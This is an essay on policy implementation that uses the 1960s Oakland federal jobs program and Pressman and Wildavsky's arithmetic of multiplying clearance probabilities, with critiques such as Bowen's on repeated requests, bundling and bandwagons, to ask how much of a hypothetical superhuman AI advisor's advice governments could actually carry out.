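# The complexity of joint action in public policy, and what it means for plans from a superhuman advisor

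## The Oakland jobs program and the idea of joint action

In the study of public policy, implementation is everything people do to turn an adopted policy into results. Research on implementation bears on how much advice a government could carry out, even if the advice were flawless. Progress in artificial intelligence has made that question less hypothetical. The advice might come from a superhuman advisor, meaning an AI system that answers questions and drafts plans better than any human expert but takes no action itself. Legislatures, agencies, companies and residents would still have to do everything else.

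Van Meter and Van Horn, in *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), say that implementation begins after a legislature has passed a law and committed funds, or after a court has ruled and issued its decree. It includes both the one-time work of putting a decision into operating terms and the continuing effort to bring about the changes the decision calls for. Because the goals and funding are already settled by then, the remaining work can look clerical.

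The best-known evidence that carrying out a policy is more than clerical work comes from a jobs program that the U.S. government started in Oakland, California, in the mid-1960s. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), first published in 1973 and cited here in its third edition, tells the program's story. Its subtitle opens with "How Great Expectations in Washington Are Dashed in Oakland" and later calls it amazing that federal programs work at all. Aaron Wildavsky was a political scientist at Berkeley, and Jeffrey Pressman was one of the students and colleagues around him. Their book was one of at least six on the city. According to *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy*, a short history of the series, NASA, the Urban Institute and the federal housing department paid for the research, and the Berkeley group set it up as a partnership with the city government. Pressman and Wildavsky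 were therefore not hostile outsiders, and the subtitle describes them as sympathetic observers.

### What the program was meant to do

The Economic Development Administration (EDA) was in charge of the program. Congress had created it within the Department of Commerce in 1965, mainly to pay for public works in depressed areas. The theory was that better docks, roads, water lines and industrial sites would make a place more competitive and so attract private employers. The laws behind the agency had grown out of concern for small industrial towns, and their sponsors had added rural areas to win votes, so a large city with high Black unemployment was a new kind of client for the EDA.

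Oakland's need for jobs was greater than the city-wide figures suggest. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, gives an unemployment rate for men of 8 percent in 1960, 6.6 percent in 1966 and 7.8 percent in 1970. The rate for women rose to 10.8 percent in 1966 before falling. Unemployment was far higher in the Black neighborhoods. In 1967 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights recorded rates for Black men over twenty of 25 percent in West Oakland, 18 percent in North Oakland and 15 percent in East Oakland. Many of the young men without work had dropped out of school and had few job skills. Another federal agency had already started a program for them, called TIDE, but Miernyk reports that it did not do especially well.

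In 1966 the Economic Development Administration had about $23 million to spend in Oakland on a port terminal, an aircraft maintenance hangar and other works. It announced that the project would bring some 3,000 jobs, which were to go to long-term unemployed residents, most of whom belonged to racial minorities.

The hangar shows how EDA meant to create jobs by funding construction. EDA would pay the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, to build the hangar, and the Port would lease it to World Airways, a private airline. World would expand its maintenance business there and hire local unemployed people, first for the construction work and then for skilled permanent jobs. Since few of them could service an aircraft, EDA and World would also arrange training. The government also needed a way to enforce World's hiring commitment, because the company might take the building and hire whomever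 it liked.

The Oakland program was an example of joint action, which goes ahead only if several separate organizations each do their part. EDA could not build the hangar, the Port could not employ mechanics, and World did not intend to pay for the building alone. The unemployed would have remained out of work if either the hangar or the training had been missing.

*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes a program that began with funds in place, local participants who seemed well disposed, and little visible conflict. The case is useful here because nearly everyone who mattered agreed at the outset. When powerful people oppose a program, it may fail for reasons that need no theory.

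### The hangar from 1966 to 1971

The contract caused the first long delay. EDA wanted the right to reclaim its money if it later found World's hiring unsatisfactory. World, the airline, objected to any such provision and would eventually accept only a hiring plan as part of the initial contract. This was much weaker than what EDA had asked for, because the plan only stated what World intended to do, and EDA had given up the clause that would have made it expensive for World to depart from the plan.

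The contract was a decision point, a moment when one or more participants must agree before a program can proceed. Each participant's agreement at a decision point is a clearance. The contract needed clearances from at least EDA and World. Pressman and Wildavsky counted seventy clearances in the Oakland program as a whole.

Another, unplanned decision point came in 1968, when the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than budgeted and asked EDA to cover the difference. That was more than a fifth of all the money EDA had set aside for Oakland. Because World wanted the hangar and it couldn't be built without the extra money, EDA saw a chance to press World again for the hiring commitments it had failed to get the first time. EDA kept pressing until early 1969, while nothing was built, and then turned the Port down.

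It is hard to say that EDA was wrong to do this, since the jobs were the reason for the project and the overrun gave the agency its only real bargaining power since signing the contract. But the bargaining took months, and it may have damaged goodwill too. At least once, World apparently threatened to leave the project if EDA exposed it to more financial risk. Early in 1969 the airline told EDA that it was withdrawing its hiring plan and offering one that promised less minority employment.

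A clearance may not last. EDA won World's agreement to a plan and later lost it. Pressman and Wildavsky thought the program failed for ordinary reasons, and this was one of them. Its managers had to collect many approvals from a variety of participants, and they had to maintain old agreements while seeking new ones.

The contracts for the architect's drawings of the hangar came only in mid-1971, nearly six years after Congress authorized the program and five years after EDA told the public that 3,000 jobs were on the way. Some of the other works moved faster, but four and a half years into the program, construction was only partly complete.

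Some people involved in the program judged it much more favorably while it was still running. Amory Bradford, a former vice president of *The New York Times* who served as EDA's special representative in Oakland, published a book about it in 1968, *Oakland's Not for Burning*. LocalWiki's article on the book describes it as written to advertise the program's success. That same year, the Port reported its overrun and the plan for training workers collapsed. Bradford may have been sincere, because a person close to such a program sees meetings and signed papers, which were most of what the program had produced at that stage.

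### How many jobs

EDA had spoken of creating 3,000 jobs. According to the usual account, the program had created fewer than 100 by the end of 1971, or 2 to 3 percent of the goal, and only a small fraction of those went to the long-term unemployed. By the same account, spending came to a little over $10 million, and EDA never paid out about $13 million more that had been scheduled.

Both numbers are open to dispute. Miernyk, working from an EDA list of projects, writes that the agency had spent more than $26 million on fifty-three projects in Oakland by the end of 1972. His total covers a longer period and many small projects, and the list may include money that EDA had approved but not yet paid, so his total and the $10 million figure probably do not measure the same thing. Still, anyone who repeats the story that the government spent $10 million on a handful of jobs should know about the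 larger figure.

Oakland's mayor, John Reading, objected to the jobs figure. After *The New York Times* ran a favorable review of the book, he wrote to the paper that the Port had recently reported more than 5,000 new jobs, about 40 percent of them for minority workers. He credited the jobs to the Seventh Street Terminal and the industrial park. If he was right, about 2,000 minority workers had found jobs through projects that the book had made famous as failures.

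Miernyk tried to settle the matter but could not, because the government's employment data covered the five-county San Francisco–Oakland labor market, too large an area for a few thousand jobs at one port to show up. He noted, though it proved little, that unemployment across the area rose from 5.0 percent in 1965 to 5.7 percent in 1972.

The mayor's number may be too high. It came from the Port, which had received the grants and had an interest in showing results. It also includes all the jobs at the sites, even those at firms that might have come without the public works or had only moved from another part of the Bay Area. Miernyk himself puts "creation" in quotation marks when he describes how EDA could take credit for a plant that a firm had already agreed to build. But the low count stops at the end of 1971, and the mayor wrote after the book's publication in 1973, so the low count may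 leave out jobs at a terminal that opened late.

The mayor's letter did not mention the hangar, so it seems not to change the account of EDA and World Airways. The case also seems to be much better evidence of delay than of final failure. Nobody disputes that the program ran years behind its promises, but it is unclear from the surviving figures whether Oakland eventually got something for the money.

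Another difficulty is that the program could have failed even if the agencies had cooperated perfectly. Miernyk thought that in Oakland EDA had picked a very hard target with little chance of success. The projects had to stimulate growth, be financially and administratively sound, and employ people who lacked the skills for the work, all on a limited budget. He also reports that the share of Oakland's working residents who had jobs in the city fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 50.6 percent in 1970. Paying for buildings is an indirect way of getting unskilled people hired, and a good advisor might have said so in 1965. To the extent that Oakland suffered from a bad plan, it is weak evidence of what would happen to a good one. The years of delay are more relevant to the question of flawless advice, because the participants spent them arguing over approvals, money and terms, which a better-designed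 program would also have needed.

### The training plan and the health center

Two smaller pieces of the program make the point about joint action more clearly than the hangar does.

Everybody needed the training plan. Without it, World could truthfully say that it had no qualified local applicants, and the long-term unemployed would not get the promised jobs even if the hangar opened on time. The plan needed approval from World, EDA, units within the Department of Labor, units within the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), and California's state employment department. These five organizations had to give more than five clearances, because several offices in each of the two federal departments had a say. Reviews and negotiations went on for almost two years. In 1968 HEW vetoed the plan, World stopped taking part in the discussions, and no one in Oakland received training under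 the plan.

HEW's review was a veto point, a place in the process where a participant can stop or delay a program. HEW used its power to end the training plan. EDA never rejected the hangar, but while it left the Port's request for more money unanswered, the effect on construction was the same as a rejection. Both agencies had a legitimate part in the program, and EDA had started it.

The West Oakland Health Center was the one part of EDA's work in Oakland that Pressman and Wildavsky judged a success. It was a relatively small project, and an official gave it sustained help.

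An official of that sort could make a difference because most delays in a program like this one begin with neglect rather than refusal. A request goes to an office where it is nobody's first concern, and it stays there until somebody asks about it. A person who follows one project for months learns which office has the papers and what that office would need to sign them. That person also remembers what each participant agreed to last time, so an agreement is less likely to lapse unnoticed.

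I would not put too much weight on the comparison, an author of a case study might say, and the caution would be right.

The health center differed from the training plan in size, in the number of organizations involved, and in having a persistent helper, so we can't tell from one success which difference mattered. Success was also easier to achieve, because the center fulfilled its purpose once it opened and treated patients. The hangar was meant to create jobs, and opening it only made hiring possible.

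EDA also set up a special task force, mostly of young staff members, to speed up the larger works in Oakland. The task force was meant to get around the agency's normal routines, an approach that Pressman and Wildavsky distrusted. Miernyk finds no evidence that it made anything go faster, so persistent attention was not enough by itself. Such attention may work where a few offices make the decisions, but fail where many do or where the people who care most have no authority over the others.

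### Why people who agree still hold a program up

HEW, World and EDA agreed that unemployed people in Oakland should have jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky therefore asked why participants who accept a program's goal still delay it, and they found several reasons. Events in the Oakland program illustrate each reason, though matching a reason to an event sometimes requires interpretation.

Competing commitments are the most obvious reason for officials to resist spending on a project they support. By the middle of 1973, EDA had obligated money for some 3,000 public works projects across the country. Oakland had received nearly a third of the public works money EDA had paid out in California by the end of 1972, and members of Congress each wanted something for their own districts. When the Port asked for another $5 million, an official could fully support the hangar and still think the money should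 go elsewhere.

A participant may also have no objection to a program but be in no hurry. The task force felt that Oakland was urgent, but according to Miernyk the rest of EDA's staff in Washington apparently did not, even though they shared the same official purpose. A month's delay made little difference to the Washington staff, but it meant a month without wages for somebody in West Oakland waiting for a job.

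Participants can also disagree about roles. World was willing to say that it would hire local people, but not to let EDA judge its hiring afterward, with the power to take money back. EDA saw itself as the buyer of a public benefit and wanted to check that it had received what it paid for, while World saw hiring as the employer's business. The two could agree fully on the importance of minority jobs and still disagree about who should decide whether World had provided them.

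Legal and procedural differences made this worse. EDA paid by reimbursement, so its partners had to spend their own money first, without knowing whether the government would accept their claims. Reimbursement is a common rule for public grants, and it protects taxpayers from paying for work that nobody does. But if a clause also lets the government reclaim the money after paying it, a company's lawyers have good reason to object, whatever its managers think of the program.

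Finally, a participant may agree wholeheartedly but lack the power to help. The task force is again the most likely example. Its members were assigned to speed things up, but they could not make decisions for HEW or an airline. The unemployed were in the weakest position, because they had the strongest interest in the program but could not give any of the clearances.

None of these reasons requires anyone to be ignorant or mistaken about the plan's merits, which is why Oakland is relevant to a government with a superhuman advisor. Excellent advice would most naturally help by getting people to agree on what to do, and Oakland already had a lot of agreement in 1966. An official who is convinced that a plan is right may still want the money for something else, or be bound by a rule that forbids signing.

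### How new the idea was

Pressman and Wildavsky believed they were opening a new field. They wrote that there was no earlier literature to guide them and that apparently nobody else had tried to distinguish policy from implementation. O'Toole calls these claims dubious. Scholars of public administration had long studied how agencies carry out policy, and in his view Pressman and Wildavsky ignored virtually all of that work. For example, the political scientist Carl Friedrich had written in 1940 that forming public policy is inseparable from executing it.

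The objection is partly about credit, and that part matters little to anyone outside the field. More importantly, O'Toole attributes the book's success to a gripping story, to which the authors fitted a theoretical explanation afterward. Many good theories begin this way, but it means that Oakland cannot serve as a test of the theory.

The authors extended their conclusion well beyond Oakland. In a passage that Profwork's *Can Implementation Work?* quotes, they advise readers to expect as a rule that "new programs will fail to get off the ground" and that those which succeed will take a long time. A single case, studied because it had gone badly, is weak evidence for a rule about programs in general. The stronger argument for the rule was a calculation about the seventy clearances.

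## The argument that chances of agreement multiply

In "The Complexity of Joint Action", the fifth chapter of their book, Pressman and Wildavsky counted the agreements that the Oakland program needed, assumed that each one was likely, and used simple arithmetic to work out the chance of getting them all. The chance was so low that it seemed to explain why a program could fail when hardly anyone opposed it.

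### How they reached seventy

They found thirty decision points in the program's history. At each one, they recorded a clearance for every participant who had to consent. This came to seventy clearances, a little over two per decision point.

The total depends on what counts as a single participant. HEW, the federal health and education department, could count as one participant in the training plan, or each of its offices with a say could count separately. Either choice is reasonable, but the probabilities have to match it. Suppose that HEW as a whole approves nine plans in ten. Someone who counts three offices and gives each a 90 percent chance of agreeing has lowered the department's chance to 73 percent without learning anything new about it. To keep the department at 90 percent, each office would have to agree about 96.5 percent of the time. So it is risky to combine the book's count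 of seventy with whatever probability sounds plausible.

They also counted the agreements afterward. Nobody in 1966 expected the Port to ask for another $5 million in 1968, so an official listing the necessary agreements at the start would have left that one out. Seventy may therefore be too high for a program that meets no surprises. It may also be too low for a program that runs to completion, because the hangar was still being planned in 1971 and finishing it would have required further agreements.

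### The formula

Let p be the clearance probability, the chance that a given clearance comes through, and let n be the number of clearances. A program that needs one clearance succeeds with probability p. If it needs two, and p is 0.9, then nine programs in ten get the first clearance, and nine-tenths of those get the second, which leaves 81 in a hundred. A third clearance leaves about 73. In general:

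chance of success = p × p × … × p (n times) = pⁿ

This multiplicative model assumes that clearances are independent, meaning that getting or missing one does not change the chance of getting another. In general, the chance of two agreements equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given that the first participant has agreed*. We can replace that conditional chance with p, the chance of a single agreement, and keep multiplying only if the clearances are independent.

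The table below gives the results for five clearances, thirty (one per decision point) and all seventy. The last column shows how many clearances bring the chance of success below one half.

| Chance of each clearance (p) | Success with 5 clearances | Success with 30 | Success with 70 | Clearances that bring success below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.028 | 14 |
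| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.042 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.0012 | 0.00000016 | 4 |

Even if participants are cooperative and each agrees 95 times in a hundred, a program that needs seventy agreements will get them all about once in 36 tries. If each participant agrees four times in five, it will get them all about once in six million tries.

The results are easier to understand by counting refusals. If each of seventy clearances has a 5 percent chance of being refused, there will be three and a half refusals on average, and the program succeeds only if there are none. As long as each refusal is unlikely, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the average number of refusals, n times (1 − p). Cutting the clearances from seventy to thirty-five, with p still at 0.95, raises the chance of success from 3 percent to about 17 percent. Keeping all seventy clearances but halving the refusal rate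 to 2.5 percent gives almost exactly the same improvement.

The formula can also be run backward to find how often people would have to agree. For an 80 percent chance of getting all seventy clearances, p must be about 0.997, which allows one refusal in about 314 requests. Most applicants would consider an office that refused one request in a hundred very obliging, but its refusal rate would still be about three times too high.

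Real participants differ in how likely they are to agree, so one can multiply seventy different probabilities instead of using a single p. For a given average, uneven probabilities lower the chance of success. Suppose that sixty-three participants are certain to agree and the other seven each have a 50 percent chance of agreeing. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance of success falls from 3 percent to less than 1 percent. I still expect most managers to prefer that program, because they would know which seven people to spend their time on. If all seventy participants were at 95 percent, managers would have no idea where the refusals would come from.

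The formula does not measure how good the plan is. A brilliant plan and a foolish one have the same chance of getting every clearance if they need the same number and each clearance is equally likely. Quality can affect the result only by changing p or n. People may agree more readily to a plan they think will work, which raises p, or a careful designer may produce a plan that needs fewer clearances, which lowers n.

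### What the argument assumes

Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. Every clearance is necessary, so one missing clearance stops the program.
2. Each participant answers yes or no.
3. The program's managers ask each participant once.
4. The answers are independent.
5. The plan stays the same from start to finish.
6. Success means that the whole plan goes ahead.

If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic, and a critic can dispute it only by disputing p or n. The premises are much easier to dispute, and Pressman and Wildavsky supported some of them better than others.

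They argued that the clearances were necessary because power in America is fragmented. The national government, the states, local authorities and private companies each control things that a program needs, and often none of them can give orders to the others. EDA, the federal agency that ran the program, had money but no authority over the Port, the airline or California's employment department. Power was divided inside the federal government too. EDA's parent department and HEW both answered to the president, yet EDA could not order HEW to approve the training plan, and no one above them stepped in to save the plan.

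This explains well why so many participants could refuse, but it does less to show that any one refusal would stop everything. HEW's veto ended the training plan, but the Port could build a marine terminal without HEW's approval, and it kept preparing to build the hangar. Putting all seventy clearances into one chain hides the fact that the promise to train the unemployed needed HEW's clearance while most of the construction did not.

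The argument also applies less widely because it relies on American conditions. A central government that runs the ports and employment offices itself might need fewer clearances for the same hangar, though it would still have to persuade the airline. According to O'Toole, the book treats having many participants as normal in most implementation. That may well be true, but the division of powers in the United States can't show that it holds in countries that divide power differently.

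Pressman and Wildavsky also defended their choice of numbers. They wanted to show that success becomes unlikely even under nearly ideal conditions, so they assumed high rates of agreement. That is a fair way to argue, since success would be even less likely if the participants were more hostile. But they did not measure these rates, and generous rates do not make up for a premise that is too strict. If participants can refuse at first and agree later, a 95 percent chance of agreement on the first request is a poor guide to whether they will agree in the end.

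Events in Oakland count against the premises that participants answer yes or no and that the plan stays the same. World Airways signed its contract only after EDA gave up the right to reclaim its money. It is unclear whether that should count as a yes. Under the formula, a refusal of the original terms should have ended the project, but it continued in a weaker form. A count of clearances obtained would not show that anything had gone wrong.

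The third edition of Pressman and Wildavsky's book gives more space to changes of this kind, with chapters called "Implementation as Evolution" and "Implementation as Mutual Adaptation". Both titles suggest a plan that changes while people carry it out, which is hard to reconcile with a calculation of whether a fixed plan survives.

The premise that success is all-or-nothing is right for some parts of the Oakland program and wrong for others. The hangar and the training did belong together. But the book covers the business loans and the health center in a separate chapter, and it considers the health center a success even while the hangar was stuck. An all-or-nothing definition would count the health center as part of a failure, even though it was serving patients in West Oakland.

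The remaining premises are that officials ask only once and that the answers are independent. But officials do ask again after a refusal, and one participant's agreement often sways the next. Either fact can greatly change the overall chance of agreement.

Most of these corrections raise the chance of success above the table's figures, but one lowers it. Although the formula treats every clearance as permanent, a participant can take one back, as World did when it withdrew its hiring plan in 1969. If each of seventy clearances has a 99 percent chance of coming through and then a 2 percent chance of lapsing before the program is finished, the chance of success drops from 49 percent to about 12 percent. A manager who records who has signed but never checks whether they still agree could badly overestimate the program's chances.

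### From refusal to delay

Pressman and Wildavsky treated vetoes as conditional. A participant who refuses is usually refusing certain terms at a certain time, and may agree after a bargain or after the opposition has lost interest. A refusal therefore usually delays a program rather than ending it. Pressman and Wildavsky explained delay by the number of decision points, the number of participants at each one, and the intensity of the participants' preferences.

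The number of decision points matters because many of them come one after another, so their delays add up. For example, there is no point in asking the architect for final drawings before the parties have agreed on who will pay for the building. Thirty decision points that take seven weeks each would take 210 weeks, or about four years, even though seven weeks is not an outrageous time for a government office to answer a letter. An extra decision point would delay the program by another seven weeks, but if everyone agrees eventually, it would not make success any less likely. In the table, by contrast, each extra decision point lowers the chance of success.

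More participants at a decision point mean a longer wait, because the program cannot move until the slowest has replied. Suppose participants take four weeks to reply on average, and their waits follow the exponential distribution, a common model for delays that are mostly short and occasionally very long. If all participants receive the papers on the same day, the average wait is four weeks for one participant, six weeks for two, and a little over nine weeks for five. If the five receive the papers in turn, each after the previous one has signed, the average wait is twenty weeks.

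Intensity is how much a participant cares. Someone who strongly wants a program will deal with the papers at once, while someone who mildly approves of it may put them off, as most of EDA's staff in Washington seem to have done. Strong opposition leads to long bargaining, as it did over World's contract. But strong support can also slow a program down. When the Port asked for more money, an agency less devoted to minority hiring than EDA might have paid or refused within a few weeks.

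This account fits Oakland's late public works better than the formula does, but it is much harder to test. Anyone who accepts a value for p and a count of clearances can calculate the expected result and compare it with the actual one. Nobody can calculate a delay from the intensity of people's preferences unless somebody has measured those preferences beforehand. Otherwise, it is too easy to look at an office that took nine months and conclude that it must have cared a great deal, or else hardly at all. Decision points are easier to count, and a planner could at least list the ones known in advance and estimate how many weeks each will take.

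A program can still fail outright when its participants delay rather than refuse. While EDA, the Port and World were negotiating, the estimated cost of the hangar rose and World reconsidered its promises. The longer a program takes, the more likely it is that a company will find a better use for its money or an agency will lose interest. Suppose a program has a 1 percent chance each month of losing a participant it can't replace. The chance that it still has all of them after four years is about 62 percent. This is the same multiplication as before, over forty-eight months instead of seventy clearances, and it applies even if every participant would eventually have said yes.

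## How repeated requests, bundling and momentum change the result

Officials usually go back with a better request after a refusal, or get two offices to settle the matter in one meeting, whereas the multiplicative model assumes that the first refusal ends the program. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, calculated that repeating and combining requests in this way makes success much more likely. The paradox in her title is that some federal programs work even though needing so many clearances should make that almost impossible.

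Bowen kept probability theory but used rules besides multiplication. Multiplying probabilities gives the chance that a series of independent events will all happen. The additive rule applies when a manager needs only one of several attempts to succeed, and conditional probabilities apply when later requests depend on earlier answers. These rules let Bowen represent four tactics that a sensible manager might try anyway: persistence, packaging, bandwagons and policy reduction. If she is right, a government's advisor can recommend how to get a plan approved as well as how to improve it.

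Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, writes that the original view was still common among policy makers and that hardly anyone had investigated it further since Bowen's critique.

Bowen treats implementation as what decision theorists call a game against nature, a choice whose outcome depends on chance and not on a rival who is trying to win. A farmer choosing when to plant plays such a game against the weather. The approach suits Oakland better than it might seem, because most participants there were not trying to defeat the jobs program. A manager can treat a busy office that mildly approves of a plan much as the farmer treats the weather, by estimating the probability that it will sign this month.

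The treatment also keeps the mathematics simple, since a fixed p makes sense only if participants do not adjust their answers to the manager's tactics. But people may notice that refusing brings a better offer, and adjust their answers accordingly.

### Asking again

Persistence means asking again after a refusal, at the price of delay. Suppose that a participant agrees with probability p each time. The first request succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and the second request then succeeds with probability p. Since these are separate ways of getting the same clearance, we add them:

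chance of a clearance in two attempts = p + (1 − p) × p = 1 − (1 − p)²

If each attempt to get a clearance succeeds with probability p = 0.80, the chance of getting it within two attempts is 0.80 + 0.16, or 0.96. For k attempts the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a program that needs n clearances gets them all with probability (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to seventy clearances. All the worked numbers in this section, including those in the table, are illustrations. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities people put into such models.

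| Chance of agreement at each request (p) | All 70 clearances, up to 2 attempts each | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.000000002 | 0.00009 | 0.01 |

With seventy clearances and p = 0.80, raising the limit from one attempt to four increases the chance of success from one in six million to nearly nine in ten. Each extra attempt divides the risk of failing to get a given clearance by five, while each extra clearance adds only a little to the total risk. A program with 140 clearances and four attempts at each therefore has a better chance (0.80) than one with seventy clearances and three attempts at each (0.57). A reformer who can either remove half the clearances or allow one more attempt at each should probably allow the extra attempt, at least if the delay would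 do little harm.

Being able to ask up to four times also adds little work, because most participants agree to the first request. The average clearance takes 1.25 requests.

The weak point is the assumption that someone who has just refused is as likely as anyone else to agree next time. Asking again can help if the person refused because of a full inbox or a missing form, but not if the reason was a legal prohibition or a settled objection. Suppose that one refusal in ten at the first request is final. With p at 0.80, each participant then has a 2 percent chance of giving a final refusal. The chance that none of the seventy does so is only 24 percent, and repeated requests cannot raise the chance of success above that. If one refusal in a hundred is final, the limit is 87 percent.

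Whether persistence rescues the program therefore depends mostly on what share of refusals are final, which can't be derived from the model. Records of formal reviews give some idea of it. The World Health Organization (WHO) Guidelines Review Committee must approve proposals for new health guidelines and later the guidelines themselves. *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines* follows documents that did not get full approval when the committee first reviewed them between 2014 and 2017. By January 2018 the committee had approved 72 percent of those proposals and 89 percent of those final guidelines. Documents were usually submitted about twice.

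Of the proposals that the committee first approved with conditions, 84 percent later passed, compared with 47 percent of those it turned down outright. The gap was much smaller for final guidelines, 94 percent against 86 percent, perhaps because a sponsor who has already written a whole guideline will fix almost any problem.

Even the 47 percent may understate the effect of persistence. Of the nineteen documents still without approval, fourteen had gone to the committee only once. Some sponsors may have given up, but others may have needed more time, since twelve of the nineteen documents dated from 2017. These are also the easiest conditions for asking again, because there is only one committee, and it explains its objections and wants good guidelines to exist. In Oakland, by contrast, World Airways did not stay to try again after HEW vetoed the training plan.

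An agency can also set rules that limit persistence. *An Evaluation of Malaysian Regulatory Process for New Active Substances* looked at twenty-six applications for new medicines, seventeen of which went through four or five rounds of questions and answers. The regulator considered allowing a maximum of five rounds and rejecting applicants who took more than six months in total to respond. Such limits are easy for an agency to defend, because endless resubmission uses up reviewers' time and lets careless applicants rely on reviewers to fix their applications. For an applicant, though, they can make a refusal final when it would otherwise have been temporary.

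### What persistence costs

If a manager may ask for each clearance as often as necessary, and no refusal is final, every program eventually succeeds and refusals only delay it. Suppose a manager makes one request a month and moves to the next clearance only after getting the current one. With p at 0.80, each clearance takes 1/0.80 = 1.25 months on average, and seventy take 87.5 months, a little over seven years.

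The total time is also fairly predictable. It would fall within five months of the average in about seven cases out of ten, because quick and slow clearances largely cancel out. A planner who knew p could therefore give a realistic finishing date at the start, though few politicians would want to announce it.

Most of the delay comes from asking for one agreement at a time. Seventy monthly requests would take seventy months even if every participant agreed at the first request, and refusals add only 17.5 months. If the manager could send all seventy requests in the same month and repeat only those that failed, the last agreement would arrive after about three and a half months on average. Real programs fall between these cases, because some requests have to wait for earlier answers. If Oakland's thirty decision points came one after another, but the manager asked everyone involved in each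 decision at the same time, the average would be about forty-five months.

A manager in a hurry should therefore look at the order of the requests before trying to win over reluctant participants. Refusals are easier to remember than a queue, so managers may well overlook the order and blame their delays on whoever said no.

One month per attempt is too short for some reviews. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a program to register HIV drugs for use in poorer countries, and it sends a formal letter listing the deficiencies in any application it won't approve as it stands. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration’s Program* reports that applications took a median of nine months to be registered if they never received such a letter, and twenty-two months if they received at least one. Some of that thirteen-month difference must reflect weaker applications, which would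 have been slower anyway, and some applicants received several letters. If each of the 17.5 refusals expected above did add thirteen months, and the clearances came one after another, refusals alone would add nineteen years. At the WHO committee's pace, where most second attempts took a month or two, they would add three years at most.

Long delays also bring back some of the risk of failure that persistence removes. At a 1 percent monthly risk of losing an irreplaceable participant, a program has about a 42 percent chance of keeping them all for 87.5 months. If better ordering shortens the work to 45 months, the chance rises to about 63 percent. The 0.89 in the table is therefore too optimistic for a program whose partners can leave, because it omits the risk of losing one during each extra attempt.

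### Settling several things at once

Packaging means settling several clearances in one negotiation. If a manager groups seventy clearances into ten packages of seven, and each package has a 90 percent chance of acceptance, the program has a 0.90¹⁰, or 35 percent, chance of success. If the manager can try each package twice, each has a 99 percent chance of acceptance, and the program's chance of success rises to 90 percent.

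The 90 percent figure needs explaining, because bundling requests doesn't by itself improve the odds. If seven participants each agree with probability 0.80, and they decide independently, the chance that all seven agree is 0.80⁷, or 21 percent. Ten packages at 21 percent have the same chance of all succeeding as seventy separate requests. Bundling therefore helps only if the negotiation makes people more willing to agree than they would have been separately.

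Bundling can often change the result because it lets people trade. An office that loses from one part of a program may gain from another, and it will accept the loss if it can be sure of the gain. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) starts from the idea that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses, and by how much. It looks at ten environmental laws and examines how combining a measure with other legislation can spread the benefits and costs. The paper is about adoption, which comes before implementation, but an agency that wants something from a port and has something to offer in return can propose the same kind of trade.

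A package can also end the delay when two participants are each willing to sign if the other signs first. Separate requests could go back and forth between them for months, but in one meeting they can sign together. EDA and World Airways were waiting on each other in roughly this way over the hangar contract.

But a package can be slower than separate requests. Suppose again that seven participants each agree with probability 0.80 in any month. If a manager asks them separately in the same month, keeps each agreement and repeats only the failed requests, getting all seven agreements takes about two months on average. If all seven must agree to the whole package in the same month, and a single refusal means asking everyone again, it takes almost five. A manager who packages requests should therefore try to keep the agreements already reached, even when the package as a whole fails.

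Packages are most vulnerable to a single determined opponent. In the example with ten packages, suppose one package includes someone who will agree only one time in five, and nothing in the package changes that person's mind. The program's chance of success falls from 35 percent to less than 8 percent. If all seventy clearances were necessary, the opponent would have done similar damage without packaging. Packaging does harm when some were unnecessary, because one opponent can then block a whole package of seven requests, six of which could have produced useful results if made separately.

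Oakland had examples of both problems. The training plan was in effect a package, and HEW blocked it. EDA created another when it tied the Port's request for more money, which needed a quick answer, to hiring commitments that World had already resisted. This delayed the hangar.

### Momentum in both directions

A bandwagon is a run of clearances in which each one makes the next more likely. To calculate the chance of the whole run, we still multiply, but each probability is now conditional on the agreements already obtained. Suppose that the first participant agrees with probability 0.80 and that every agreement halves the next participant's chance of refusing. The chances of refusal are then 20 percent, 10 percent, 5 percent and so on, and the program succeeds with probability

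0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …

which comes to about 65 percent for seventy clearances. The chance of getting the first five is about 66 percent, so the other sixty-five make almost no difference. In a strong bandwagon, the length of the list hardly matters.

A manager should therefore put most of the effort into the first clearances. If the manager can repeat a request only for the first three, and agreeing to the second request counts as much as agreeing to the first, the overall chance of success rises from 65 percent to about 90 percent. Spreading second attempts evenly over a long list would waste nearly all of them.

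The order of the requests also matters. When answers are independent, the order does not affect the chance of success, but the manager should start with the person most likely to refuse, because an early refusal saves wasted work. When there is a bandwagon, the manager should ask that person last. Suppose three participants start with a 40, 10 and 10 percent chance of refusing, and each agreement halves the chance of refusal for everyone still to be asked. The program succeeds 56 percent of the time if the manager asks the difficult participant first, and 77 percent of the time if the manager asks that participant last.

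A later paper, *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007), studies how to start such a run. In its model, a sponsor wants a group to approve a proposal and can choose which members to inform. The sponsor should give information selectively to key members, whose support then sways the others in a "persuasion cascade". This works better when members' interests are similar, because one member's approval is informative only to others who want much the same thing. HEW's approval of a training plan might have reassured the Department of Labor about the plan's quality, but World Airways would have learned very little from it about whether the contract was good for an airline. The sponsor also needs only a qualified majority, so it can leave out the members who are hardest to persuade, which a manager who needs every clearance cannot do.

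The halving in the example is also a strong assumption. If each agreement reduces the next chance of refusal by only a tenth, the program gets all seventy clearances about 12 percent of the time. That is far higher than the original result for p = 0.80, but the program would still probably fail.

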